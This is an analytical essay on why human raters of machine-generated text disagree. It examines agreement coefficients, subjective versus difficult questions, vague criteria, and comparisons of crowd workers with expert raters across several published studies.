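Since skew can produce a low score, researchers can also use it as an excuse for one. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, had a language model assemble stories, which they call Frankentexts, mostly from passages copied out of human-written books. Three freelancers read 30 of them and answered three questions about each: whether it was relevant to the writing prompt, whether it was coherent, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The published figures imply the following:

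| Question | Share of the more common answer | Stories with a unanimous answer | Agreement between pairs of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92% | 23 of 30 | 84% | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 71% | 15 of 30 | 67% | 0.19 |
| Human or AI author | 61% | 7 of 30 | 49% | −0.075 |

Pham and colleagues attribute the low kappas to skewed labels, citing Feinstein and Cicchetti. This explanation is convincing for relevance. Nearly every story was relevant, so the evaluation hardly tested whether the raters could recognise an irrelevant one. The three raters gave only about eight "no" answers in total, and they never all answered "no" for the same story.

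Skewed labels do not explain the low score for authorship, because the answers were fairly evenly divided. The raters still agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. They were unanimous on seven stories, while three people guessing in the same proportions would have been unanimous on about nine. The raters may have had no way of telling who wrote the stories, or the question may not have had a clear answer, since a model had arranged words written mostly by humans. Coherence is an intermediate case. Its split of 71% to 29% lowers kappa somewhat, but raters who agreed 90% of the time would still have had a kappa of about 0.76 with that split.

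In a second evaluation, three raters compared 20 Frankentexts with 20 stories that the model wrote in the ordinary way, scoring them from 1 to 7. Alpha ranged from 0.52 for creativity to 0.81 for language use. Mixing two kinds of story may have improved agreement by giving the raters larger differences to score. But the scale and the questions had also changed, and the raters saw the stories side by side, so the improvement can't be attributed to the greater variety of stories alone.

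In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025) asked four experts to score four analyses of the same patient interviews, one by human researchers and three by language models. The experts rated each analysis from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and coherence. The human analysis had the highest average score, 4.56, and the lowest alpha, 0.55, although about 86% of ratings were within one point of each other. Moskalewicz and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the experts' scores varying between 4 and 5, which still counted as disagreement.

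Bunching at the top of the scale probably lowered the alpha, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. The analysis by Google's Gemini model also scored high, with an average of 4.21 and the same range of 3 to 5, yet its alpha was 0.84. The analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.65, well away from the top, and its alpha was only 0.69. The experts might also have disagreed about the human analysis because two of the four had helped to write it. Each of these alphas is uncertain, since there were only eight criteria per analysis.

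### What to report beside alpha

Researchers can make the effect of the texts much easier to recognise by publishing three things with the coefficient. One is raw agreement. For scores on a scale, the average gap between raters is useful because it does not depend on how widely the texts' scores are spread. The gap is 0.8 points for both sets of ten stories above, so a reader could see that the raters were equally precise.

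Raw agreement needs a definition, though, because the term could refer to several measures. For the authorship question, Pham and colleagues report a figure of 0.74, which matches the share of individual answers that agreed with the majority. With three raters and two possible answers, this share cannot fall below 0.67. Pairs of raters agreed 49% of the time, and all three raters agreed on 23% of the stories.

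The distribution of ratings shows whether the texts varied much in the quality being rated. James recommends reporting how common each label was and a measure of how far the raters' labels diverged. When there are only two labels, researchers can also report agreement on each one separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested. For the 100 sums, agreement is 98% on "right" and 33% on "wrong", which shows where the raters disagree better than any single coefficient does. Di Eugenio and Glass object that many labels produce too many extra figures to be helpful, but a yes-or-no question needs only two.

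A confidence interval shows how much the result depends on a handful of items. Resampling the 100 sums gives a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.80, which spans chance agreement to the stricter conventional cut-off. In the version where half the sums are wrong, agreement is also 96%, but the interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. For alpha, researchers can use Gwet's formula instead of resampling.

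Only a better sample can do much to narrow an interval as wide as the first. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff advises researchers to include enough items from each category to produce at least five chance agreements on it. If only 3% of marks are "wrong", that would take more than 5,500 sums. Adding sums that are known to be wrong takes far less work, but alpha then describes the enriched sample, and the researchers should report how they chose it.

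## What is the argument that low agreement belongs to the task?

Some researchers argue that low agreement can be a correct finding about the texts or the question. The argument has three steps:

1. Some questions about a text have no single right answer.
2. Competent raters who consider such a question carefully will sometimes give different answers.
3. A low agreement score then describes the question and does not discredit the raters.

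Few people would deny the first two steps for a question such as whether a story is moving. The third is harder to establish in a particular study. Even when a question has several right answers, raters may also disagree because they rushed or misread the instructions. To use the argument, a team has to show that its question allows different answers and that its raters disagreed for that reason.

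### Difficulty and subjectivity

The argument applies only to subjective questions, where careful, competent raters can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, one reader may find a story's unhappy ending satisfying while another finds it contrived. The argument does not cover questions that are merely difficult, which have a right answer that raters often miss. If raters are checking a two-page calculation for mistakes, one who overlooks a wrong sign on the second page has made an error.

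Difficulty and subjectivity can produce the same agreement score. Suppose raters check a set of calculations, half of which contain a mistake, and each rater judges 75% of them correctly. Two raters will agree on 62.5% of the calculations (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and alpha will be about 0.25. Now suppose readers say whether they like each story in a set, and half the stories each please 75% of readers while the rest each please 25%. Two readers will agree just as often as the two raters did, and alpha will be the same.

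Adding raters helps much more when they are checking calculations than when they are judging a story. If the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine will judge about 95% of the calculations correctly. A vote of nine readers will usually identify the more popular opinion of a story, but the readers in the minority are not mistaken.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the distinction as an equation:

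right answer for one rater = shared answer + that rater's stable difference in interpretation

If a question is only difficult, the last term is zero for everybody. If it is subjective, each rater can have their own right answer. In both cases, a rating may still miss the right answer because the item is confusing, the rater has a habit such as scoring severely, or the rater was briefly inattentive. Showing that a question is subjective therefore doesn't show that the ratings are free of error. For example, a reader who mixes up two characters may give a story a score that doesn't reflect even their own taste.

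### When better guidelines do not help

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, tried to write guidelines that would make raters agree, and concluded that some disagreement would always remain. They studied programs that read a paragraph and write a question about it. Raters judged whether each question was grammatical, comprehensible and fluent, and how pertinent it was, meaning how directly the paragraph answered it.

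The researchers ran three pilots. In each, two of them and two volunteers judged 30 questions, and the researchers then revised the definitions and examples. Finally, seven raters judged ten more questions. Agreement was below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11. Over all 100 questions, the researchers counted 55 disagreements about language and 78 about pertinence. They traced the disagreements to five main causes.

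| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Style and taste | Some British raters found a question ending "published in what city?" awkward and preferred "which" |
| Background knowledge | Only raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who* could make sense of a scrambled question about Time Lords |
| Personal assumptions | Raters who assumed that every team finishes the season found "Which team finished the regular season?" meaningless |
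| Common-sense inference | One rater would not infer a book's place of publication from its place of printing |
| Attention to detail | Some raters missed that a question said "Palace of Four Windows" where the paragraph said "Winds" |

Not all of these causes suggest that disagreement is inevitable. The raters who missed "Windows" made a mistake, so that example shows that the task is difficult. Guidelines could settle much of the disagreement about knowledge, assumptions and inference by telling raters what kind of reader to imagine and how far to go beyond the text. Only the choice between "what" and "which" is clearly a matter of taste. The coefficients are also very uncertain because the final round covered only ten questions.

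Amidei and colleagues cite a study by Sampson and Babarczy in which two experts annotated English grammar using 449 pages of guidelines and still disagreed. Sampson and Babarczy concluded that the main obstacle was following a well-defined scheme, more than creating one. This suggests that careful definitions cannot guarantee agreement, but also that the disagreement came more from the difficulty of the task than from its subjectivity.

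An experiment by Godwin and Piwek seems to contradict the argument. Three raters discussed the criteria for judging machine-written questions and repeated the process three times, and their agreement reached 0.94 on one of five criteria. Amidei and colleagues reply that the process takes too long for large evaluations, and that another group might settle on different conventions. The second point is important because if one group agrees to accept "what city" and another agrees to reject it, each will have high internal agreement, but neither will have discovered a right answer.

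They also warn that pursuing agreement can distort what developers build. People use many different sentences for the same purpose, and raters agree most easily about very simple sentences or obviously broken ones. If guidelines rule out a natural phrasing because raters disagree about it, developers will learn to avoid that phrasing, and their systems may write less like people. Amidei and colleagues therefore suggest setting an expected range of agreement for each task, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. A score above the range might mean the guidelines constrained the raters too much.

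This warning is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because nobody built a system using the stricter guidelines. A more ordinary explanation for the high agreement on very simple and broken sentences is that mixing good and terrible texts makes the items differ more in quality. An upper limit on agreement could therefore lead researchers to distrust ratings only because their texts varied widely.

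### Splits that persist with many raters

With four raters, a split of two against two might reflect two defensible readings or a couple of mistakes. To find out which was more likely, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to rate each of 500 pairs of short sentences from five existing datasets. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The researchers removed people whose answers rarely matched anyone else's, and rescaled the remaining answers to allow for differences in how people used the slider. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

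If a pair has one right answer and raters make random errors, the ratings should cluster around that answer. If a pair has two common readings, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings.

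About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and few had a third. In one of these pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force, and in another, about whether what a person confesses must be true. However, a single cluster was enough for most pairs. Two raters' answers had an average correlation of only 0.48 before the researchers removed any raters, so the persistent splits probably explain only part of the disagreement.

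One objection is that raters may disagree because single sentences lack context, so they imagine different situations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking about the same kinds of relationships between words presented alone, in sentences and in paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could explain the increase. However, random errors from tired raters should not form a second cluster of ratings, and the evidence for extra clusters was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary.

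Later papers sometimes overstate Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's main finding. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the raters disagreed in "stable, individually-coherent ways". But each person in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study judged a pair only once, so the study showed stable patterns across groups of ratings without testing whether individuals would repeat their answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also kept their instructions deliberately light and asked people to use their best judgement, so some of the splits may reflect different ideas of how strict to be.

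Chew and colleagues analysed data in which four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs of a similar kind and explained each label. Two months later, the same raters judged whether the pooled labels and explanations made sense, without knowing who had written them. On a typical ambiguous pair, a rater's label differed from the consensus about 35% of the time, compared with 6% on a typical unambiguous pair. Yet raters were somewhat less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous pairs than on unambiguous ones.

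That is what one would expect if the raters had different readings and stood by them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous pairs from patterns in the same data. Their definition of an ambiguous pair therefore partly built in the frequent departures from consensus, and it may also have partly built in the raters' tendency to keep their labels.

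### Why people prefer different chatbot answers

Most generated text is very different from sentence pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four raters said which answer they preferred. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both well below a cut-off of 0.67.

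Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was close to indifferent. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these pairs and identified ten possible causes of disagreement. The table lists the most common ones. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
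|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request that allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Many of these are reasonable grounds for raters to differ. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one rater may want a list of considerations and another may want a couple of sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors.

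The study makes that conclusion plausible but does not establish it. The researchers assigned causes of disagreement by examining the answers, and two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or format. They could find a sensible cause even when a careless rater had clicked at random. Their list has no category for careless rating, since "errors" refers to the chatbot's mistakes. A rater may overlook such a mistake because it is hard to spot, or notice it and think it unimportant, which may be a matter of taste.

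The researchers also had trouble agreeing about the causes. When three of them labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, only the first is high enough for tentative conclusions. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, although length and format very likely have some effect.

### Valid disagreement

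Researchers had been moving towards this view for years. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty called it a myth that every text has one true label. Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluations should take disagreement into account instead of comparing systems with a single correct answer. Plank's 2022 paper drew attention to "human label variation", which *EVADE* (2025) describes as different but plausible labels for the same item.

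By August 2026, treating disagreement on subjective tasks as signal was "now established", according to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026). *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) is more cautious. It studies the unstated connections that readers infer between pieces of text, and points out that some of the variation comes from raters misinterpreting what they read.

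Baden and colleagues offer a more precise account of when disagreement is legitimate. They call disagreement valid if it reflects a real property of the text or the available categories and recurs when other people rate the same material. It can arise in three ways:

- The text gives too little information. During the 2020 US election campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" The first part predicts a win and the second part casts doubt on it, so coders can reasonably differ about what he was predicting.
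- The text has several meanings at once. Palestinian protesters carried a sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948", which recalled the last words of George Floyd, a Black American killed by US police. The sign clearly criticises Israel, but coders can differ about whether it also criticises the United States.
- Two categories describe the same meaning. If a politician says that Trump "will likely not win", one coder can record a likely defeat and another an unlikely win. Both have understood the sentence perfectly.

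All three can affect ratings of generated text. A story may leave open whether its narrator is lying, or it may work as both a love story and a satire. If a character dies in one chapter and attends a wedding in the next, one rater may mark a factual contradiction and another a plot hole.

The third problem is usually easier to fix than the other two. Since the raters agree about what the text means, researchers can combine the overlapping categories or add a rule for choosing between them. Baden and colleagues caution that such rules are arbitrary, and that raters make more mistakes when there are more rules. Readers can learn something about the rating scheme from this kind of low agreement, but very little about whether the text is open to interpretation.

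When a text has several readings, forcing coders to agree can remove what researchers want to study. In a project on references to conspiracy theories in online comments, only a tiny fraction of comments contained an unambiguous reference. Coders who counted only those would have agreed more easily but missed most of the allusions. This supports Amidei and colleagues' warning that a more reproducible measure can be less valid.

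Baden and colleagues argue mainly from such examples and don't measure how much of the disagreement in a typical study is valid. Their account also fits ambiguous texts better than differences in taste. They expect valid disagreement to appear on particular texts regardless of who rates them, and they treat a pattern that one rater shows across many texts as coder bias. A reader who dislikes every sentimental story would therefore count as biased, even though that dislike is not a mistake.

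*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also treats patterns in individual raters' labels as informative. The four raters it analyzes used the labels at different rates, and some pairs agreed more than others. These patterns could come from stable tastes, but they could equally come from some raters habitually misunderstanding an instruction, so researchers need other evidence to tell which they have found.

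### Agreement as a minimum requirement

Artstein and Poesio argue that researchers need acceptable agreement before they can claim that ratings capture "some kind of observable reality". They treat raters as measuring instruments. If several instruments give unrelated readings of the same thing, there is no reason to believe any of them, however sensible each looks on its own.

Their objection is hard to answer when alpha is close to zero. Suppose every story in a set pleases 60% of readers. Two readers will give the same answer 52% of the time, and alpha will be about 0. The ratings would look the same if the readers never opened the stories and each answered "yes" at random 60% of the time. The researchers might be right that the readers' tastes really differed, but a single round of ratings would provide no evidence for it.

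Divided opinion can be an observable fact about a text. If 40 readers judge two stories, and they split evenly on one but nearly all like the other, another group of readers could confirm that difference. Requiring individual raters to agree would miss it, because that requirement assumes each item should have one label. With the usual three raters, however, researchers can hardly tell a story that divides readers evenly from one that most people like, so a claim about divided opinion needs more raters per text than most evaluations use.

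The two sides may also be closer than they appear. Artstein and Poesio allow that raters may be inconsistent because the rating scheme does not suit the data. That explanation arguably fits cases where a text has two defensible readings and raters have to choose one. Defenders of valid disagreement would add only that the raters have done nothing wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that a rating scheme can create disagreement between people who hold the same view. Suppose two raters both think "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic. If they have to choose one, the first may pick "yes" and the second "no". Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this effect from real differences of interpretation and from inattention. They suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable,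 or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it.

One experiment compared two ways of choosing an AI judge from five commercial language models that rated toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual method, which compares each model with a single human answer, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Improving the rating scheme can therefore be more useful than discarding the ratings or accepting the disagreement as inevitable.

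### Vague criteria

Raters may also disagree because the researchers didn't make clear what they were asking. In the scores, this looks much like a difference in taste. If one rater takes "fluent" to mean free of grammatical errors and another takes it to mean pleasant to read, they can give the same text very different scores even if they agree about its grammar and style.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) shows how common such confusion might be. Howcroft and colleagues examined 165 papers with human evaluations from specialist text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of individual criteria under 204 names, which Howcroft and colleagues judged to refer to only 71 distinct criteria. A single name could also have many meanings, and "fluency" had 15. Just over half of the papers did not define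 any of their criteria.

Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 questions that covered several qualities at once, such as questions that explained fluency in terms of both grammar and readability. Suppose two raters agree that a text deserves 5 for grammar and 1 for readability. If the first gives grammar 80% of the weight and the second gives it 20%, their overall scores will be 4.2 and 1.8, even though they agree about both qualities. Asking about grammar and readability separately would remove the disagreement.

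Variation between papers does not prove that raters within one study understood a criterion differently, since the raters may have received instructions that the paper left out. But 311 of the 478 evaluations did not report the question that raters answered. When such a paper explains low agreement by saying that fluency is subjective, readers cannot check whether the wording of the question caused it.

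The survey also shows how hard it is to find the cause of low agreement. Nine of the researchers independently tested their labelling scheme on ten other papers, and alpha for the criterion was 0.12. The figures of 71 criteria and 15 meanings are therefore probably rough. Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low alpha partly to papers that gave too little information, which is the first of Baden and colleagues' sources of valid disagreement. Howcroft and colleagues also say that some raters matched one name to several criteria, which made agreement harder.

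The researchers revised their instructions between two tests. Alpha for the type of rating scale rose from 0.08 to 0.39, while alpha for the criterion fell from 0.20 to 0.12. They caution against comparing the tests directly because they also changed the categories. Still, the results suggest that clearer instructions improved agreement on the type of rating scale but not on the criterion. A team that revises its guidelines before blaming the task can learn which of its own criteria benefit from clearer instructions.

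More recent work still treats the problem as open. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) lists an underspecified task as a source of disagreement separate from ambiguous items and subjective raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) says that researchers rarely consider whether their labels properly cover the concept they want to measure, and recommends defining concepts clearly before testing validity in other ways.

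### Subjectivity as an excuse

If researchers treat high agreement as proof of reliability and low agreement as proof of subjectivity, no agreement score can count against their evaluation. A team with careless raters could explain its low agreement in the same way as a team with thoughtful raters who have different tastes. That explanation would be especially convenient for a team that had expected high agreement and called the question subjective only after seeing the coefficient.

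Calling a question subjective also limits what its scores can show, which researchers do not always acknowledge. Suppose one system's stories average 3.8 for quality and another's average 3.5. If readers can legitimately disagree about quality, the averages describe how much these readers liked the stories, and a group with different tastes might reverse the order. A team that attributes low agreement to taste therefore cannot present the higher average as a fact about quality for all readers.

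Baden and colleagues expect valid disagreement to recur, which answers the charge that it is unfalsifiable. If ten readers split evenly over whether a story's narrator is lying, another ten similar readers should also be divided about that story. If the first ten all agreed about a second story, the next ten should mostly agree about it too. Random carelessness would not produce this pattern, since the second group's disagreements would fall on different stories. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results partly support the prediction. The clusters they found also predicted ratings they had set aside, but all the ratings came from the same pool of people.

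Baden and colleagues also propose subtracting valid disagreement from observed disagreement, so that good studies of ambiguous texts can pass conventional cut-offs. This would be reasonable if researchers could measure the valid part independently. But if they decided case by case which disagreements to excuse, they could raise their own agreement scores as far as they liked.

Even disagreement that recurs does not always mean that several answers are right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, while others correctly say 5 cents. A new group will split in much the same way, but 10 cents will still be wrong. A vague criterion can also produce recurring splits, because each new group will include people who take "fluent" to mean grammatical and people who take it to mean pleasant to read.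 To claim that both answers are right, researchers also need to show that raters understood the question the same way and could give a good reason for either answer.

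## When does low agreement come from a badly run evaluation?

Low agreement comes from a badly run evaluation if better raters or a better design would have produced more agreement about the same texts. Several teams have tested this by keeping the texts roughly the same and changing who rated them or how. Most of these experiments predate 2025 and used language models that are now obsolete, so their scores for particular systems are out of date, though their findings about raters are probably less so.

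### Crowd workers and English teachers

Many researchers recruit raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared these crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 200 stories by users of the forum Reddit and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, all cut to 150 words or fewer. Three people scored each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers ran the task with human stories on three different days, with new crowd workers each time. Alpha was low almost everywhere:

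| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Crowd, human stories, day 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Crowd, human stories, day 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Teachers, human stories | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |

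On the human stories, the teachers agreed no better than the crowd workers of day 1, but they were much better at telling the two kinds of story apart. That difference is a reason to pay for teachers, and the agreement scores on human stories don't show it. The next table shows how much higher the human stories scored on average.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story at a time | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
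| Crowd, both kinds side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

GPT-2's text often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences. A careful reader should therefore find a large gap in relevance, but the crowd workers on day 3 found almost none.

Alpha did not show this difference between the groups because Karpinska and colleagues calculated it separately for each kind of story, which left out the contrast between the kinds, where the teachers saw the clearest difference. When estimated from the published averages and standard deviations for all 400 stories together, alpha for relevance is about 0.50 for the teachers and 0.18 for the crowd. This estimate treats the scores as interval ratings and uses the day 1 ratings of the human stories. The teachers' alpha is still below 0.67, but their agreement no longer looks similar to the crowd's.

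Some crowd workers cannot have read the stories properly. One had a median time of 13 seconds per story, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. When the researchers removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. If 42% of ratings were random, only about a third of all pairs (0.58 × 0.58) would contain two real ratings, and an alpha of 0.80 among attentive readers would fall to about 0.27.

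That happens to match the crowd's agreement about relevance on day 1. But the teachers spent 70 seconds on a typical human story and still reached only 0.25, so agreement can be this low without carelessness. Careful readers can differ about relevance, and the human stories may have varied too little in relevance to give a high alpha.

Stricter recruitment did not reliably improve agreement. Alpha for relevance rose from 0.13 to 0.27 when the researchers admitted only experienced workers from English-speaking countries, but it was 0.02 among the day 2 workers, who met the same requirements. If the team had run the task only once, it could easily have credited the requirements with an improvement that was partly luck.

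Showing a human story and a GPT-2 story together had a clearer effect, but only on average scores. Crowd workers rated the human stories much higher for relevance, while alpha over both kinds of story rose only from about 0.18 to 0.21. The comparison probably helped them see what a good or bad score should mean. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most crowd workers rated only one or two.

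The teachers also made mistakes. Two of them met to review 60 cases on which they had disagreed most, leaving out likability because it is so subjective. They first rated each story again without seeing their earlier scores, and about 20% of the disagreements disappeared, so those had been lapses of attention. Discussion then settled 80% of the remaining cases. Some had come from missing background knowledge, and others from an unclear rule, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. The cases they could not settle came from differences in how strict the teachers were.

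Karpinska and colleagues repeated the experiment with three certified teachers hired through the freelance website Upwork. These teachers also rated the human stories higher for coherence, relevance and likability. The researchers say they agreed more than the first three teachers did. That is true for five of the eight coefficients, but alpha for the relevance of GPT-2's stories dropped from 0.54 to 0.25. With only three raters in each group, one unusually strict or lenient person can change the result considerably.

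Qualified raters were not much more expensive. Ratings of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers, $187.50 from the first teachers and $262.50 through Upwork. Crowd workers may still be adequate for some criteria. The 2022 survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports a finding that they struggle to judge whether a summary is useful or repetitive but can rate other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

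### Crowd workers and professional translators

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found a similar contrast in translation. They collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The ratings covered 1,418 segments (roughly sentences) from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each with ten translations, two or three of them by people.

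Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same versions on the same 0-to-6 scale. There were 276 crowd workers for German and 70 for English, and each segment got one crowd rating. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them rated each segment.

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd workers did not. In the Chinese-to-English set, the crowd workers placed the two human translations second and seventh out of ten. In the English-to-German set, they placed one human translation fifth, below a machine translation. The translators who produced it had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

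The professionals' average scores for the ten German versions also differed more, ranging over 1.84 points compared with 0.46 for the crowd. This complicates the earlier point about item spread, because a narrow spread of scores can mean either that the texts are alike or that the raters cannot tell them apart.

Each segment had only one crowd rating, so the experiment cannot show how well crowd workers agreed with each other. It provides evidence about their accuracy, and a shared preference for literal translations could have lowered accuracy without lowering agreement.

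Freitag and colleagues also tried a different method, in which a separate group of professionals marked every error they found. Each translation received 5 points for a major error and usually 1 for a minor one. This produced nearly the same ranking of systems as the professionals' 0-to-6 scores, but on individual segments the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5 (on a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The raters who marked errors also differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave 26% more error points than average and the most lenient 29% fewer. Using professionals therefore helped much more with ranking systems than with judging individual sentences.

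### Recognising machine-written text

Researchers can check raters directly when they ask whether a person or a machine wrote a text, because that question has a right answer. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers to judge five texts each. Some saw human and GPT-2 texts, and others saw human texts and texts by the newer GPT-3. The workers were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 groups and 49.9% of the time in the GPT-3 groups, where guessing would give 50%. Alpha for the GPT-3 groups ranged from 0.00 to 0.05 across stories, news and recipes.

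The workers' explanations help account for this. Nearly half of their reasons concerned the form of the text, such as spelling or style, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Some workers also took spelling errors as a sign of a human author, while others took them as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Practice on three texts with feedback worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. The highest alpha was 0.11, in a group that was right only half the time.

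Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, however, found that some readers can tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. Nine freelancers read the same 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, a later model. The four who rarely used AI, or used it only for purposes other than writing, flagged 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones. The five who often used AI for writing or editing caught 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

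Russell and colleagues do not report alpha, but if raters made their mistakes independently, the alpha estimated from these rates would be about 0 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. The choice of raters could therefore move alpha from chance level to the strictest common cut-off, even with the same articles and the same question.

The 93% is too high an estimate for frequent AI users in general, because the researchers selected these experts for accuracy. One was the top performer in a pilot. The team then tested another ten frequent users, and only four passed a screening on five hard articles and scored at least 90% on the full set.

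Later rounds are a fairer test, since the five experts had already been chosen. On 240 new articles, half of them machine-written, their majority vote was wrong only once. But one expert caught only 5 of 30 articles by the model o1-pro, and none of the 30 it wrote when instructed to avoid detection. In that last round, the experts' error rates imply an alpha of only about 0.4, yet the majority was right about all 60 articles. The low agreement came mostly from that one expert, who had learned to treat informal language as a sign of human writing.

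The two experiments differed in much more than the raters' experience:

| | Clark and colleagues | Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowd workers | Freelancers; the experts passed an accuracy test |
| Texts per rater | 5 | 60, or 300 for the experts |
| Pay per text | $0.25 before training | $2 |
| Material | Excerpts of just over 100 words from stories, local news and recipes | Nonfiction articles, typically 600 to 800 words |
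| Models | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro |

A longer article contains more clues, and chatbots tend to repeat certain words and sentence patterns that GPT-3 may not have repeated. Also, nobody in 2021 had years of practice editing chatbot prose. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much the raters mattered by comparing the two experiments. Both groups in Russell and colleagues' first round read the same articles, so comparing those groups does show how much the raters mattered. The same question can look impossible with one group of raters and fairly easy with another. The models in both experiments are now old, so even these experts might do worse on current ones.

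*LongEval* (2023) describes a smaller test of the same kind, in which raters had to spot errors that the researchers had planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with good records were right 62% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for three of them was 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers might have concluded from the Mechanical Turk results alone that errors in summaries are a matter of opinion.

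### Agreement after discussion

Experts do not always agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts.

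The average scores from crowd workers and experts had a correlation close to 0, which random error cannot explain. Five crowd workers rated each summary, so an alpha of 0.49 for single ratings implies a reliability of about 0.83 for their averages. The same calculation gives about 0.68 for the experts' first-round scores. With averages this reliable, the two groups' scores should have correlated strongly if both groups were measuring the same quality.

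Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowd workers formed one overall impression and let it influence all four scores. For example, one summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

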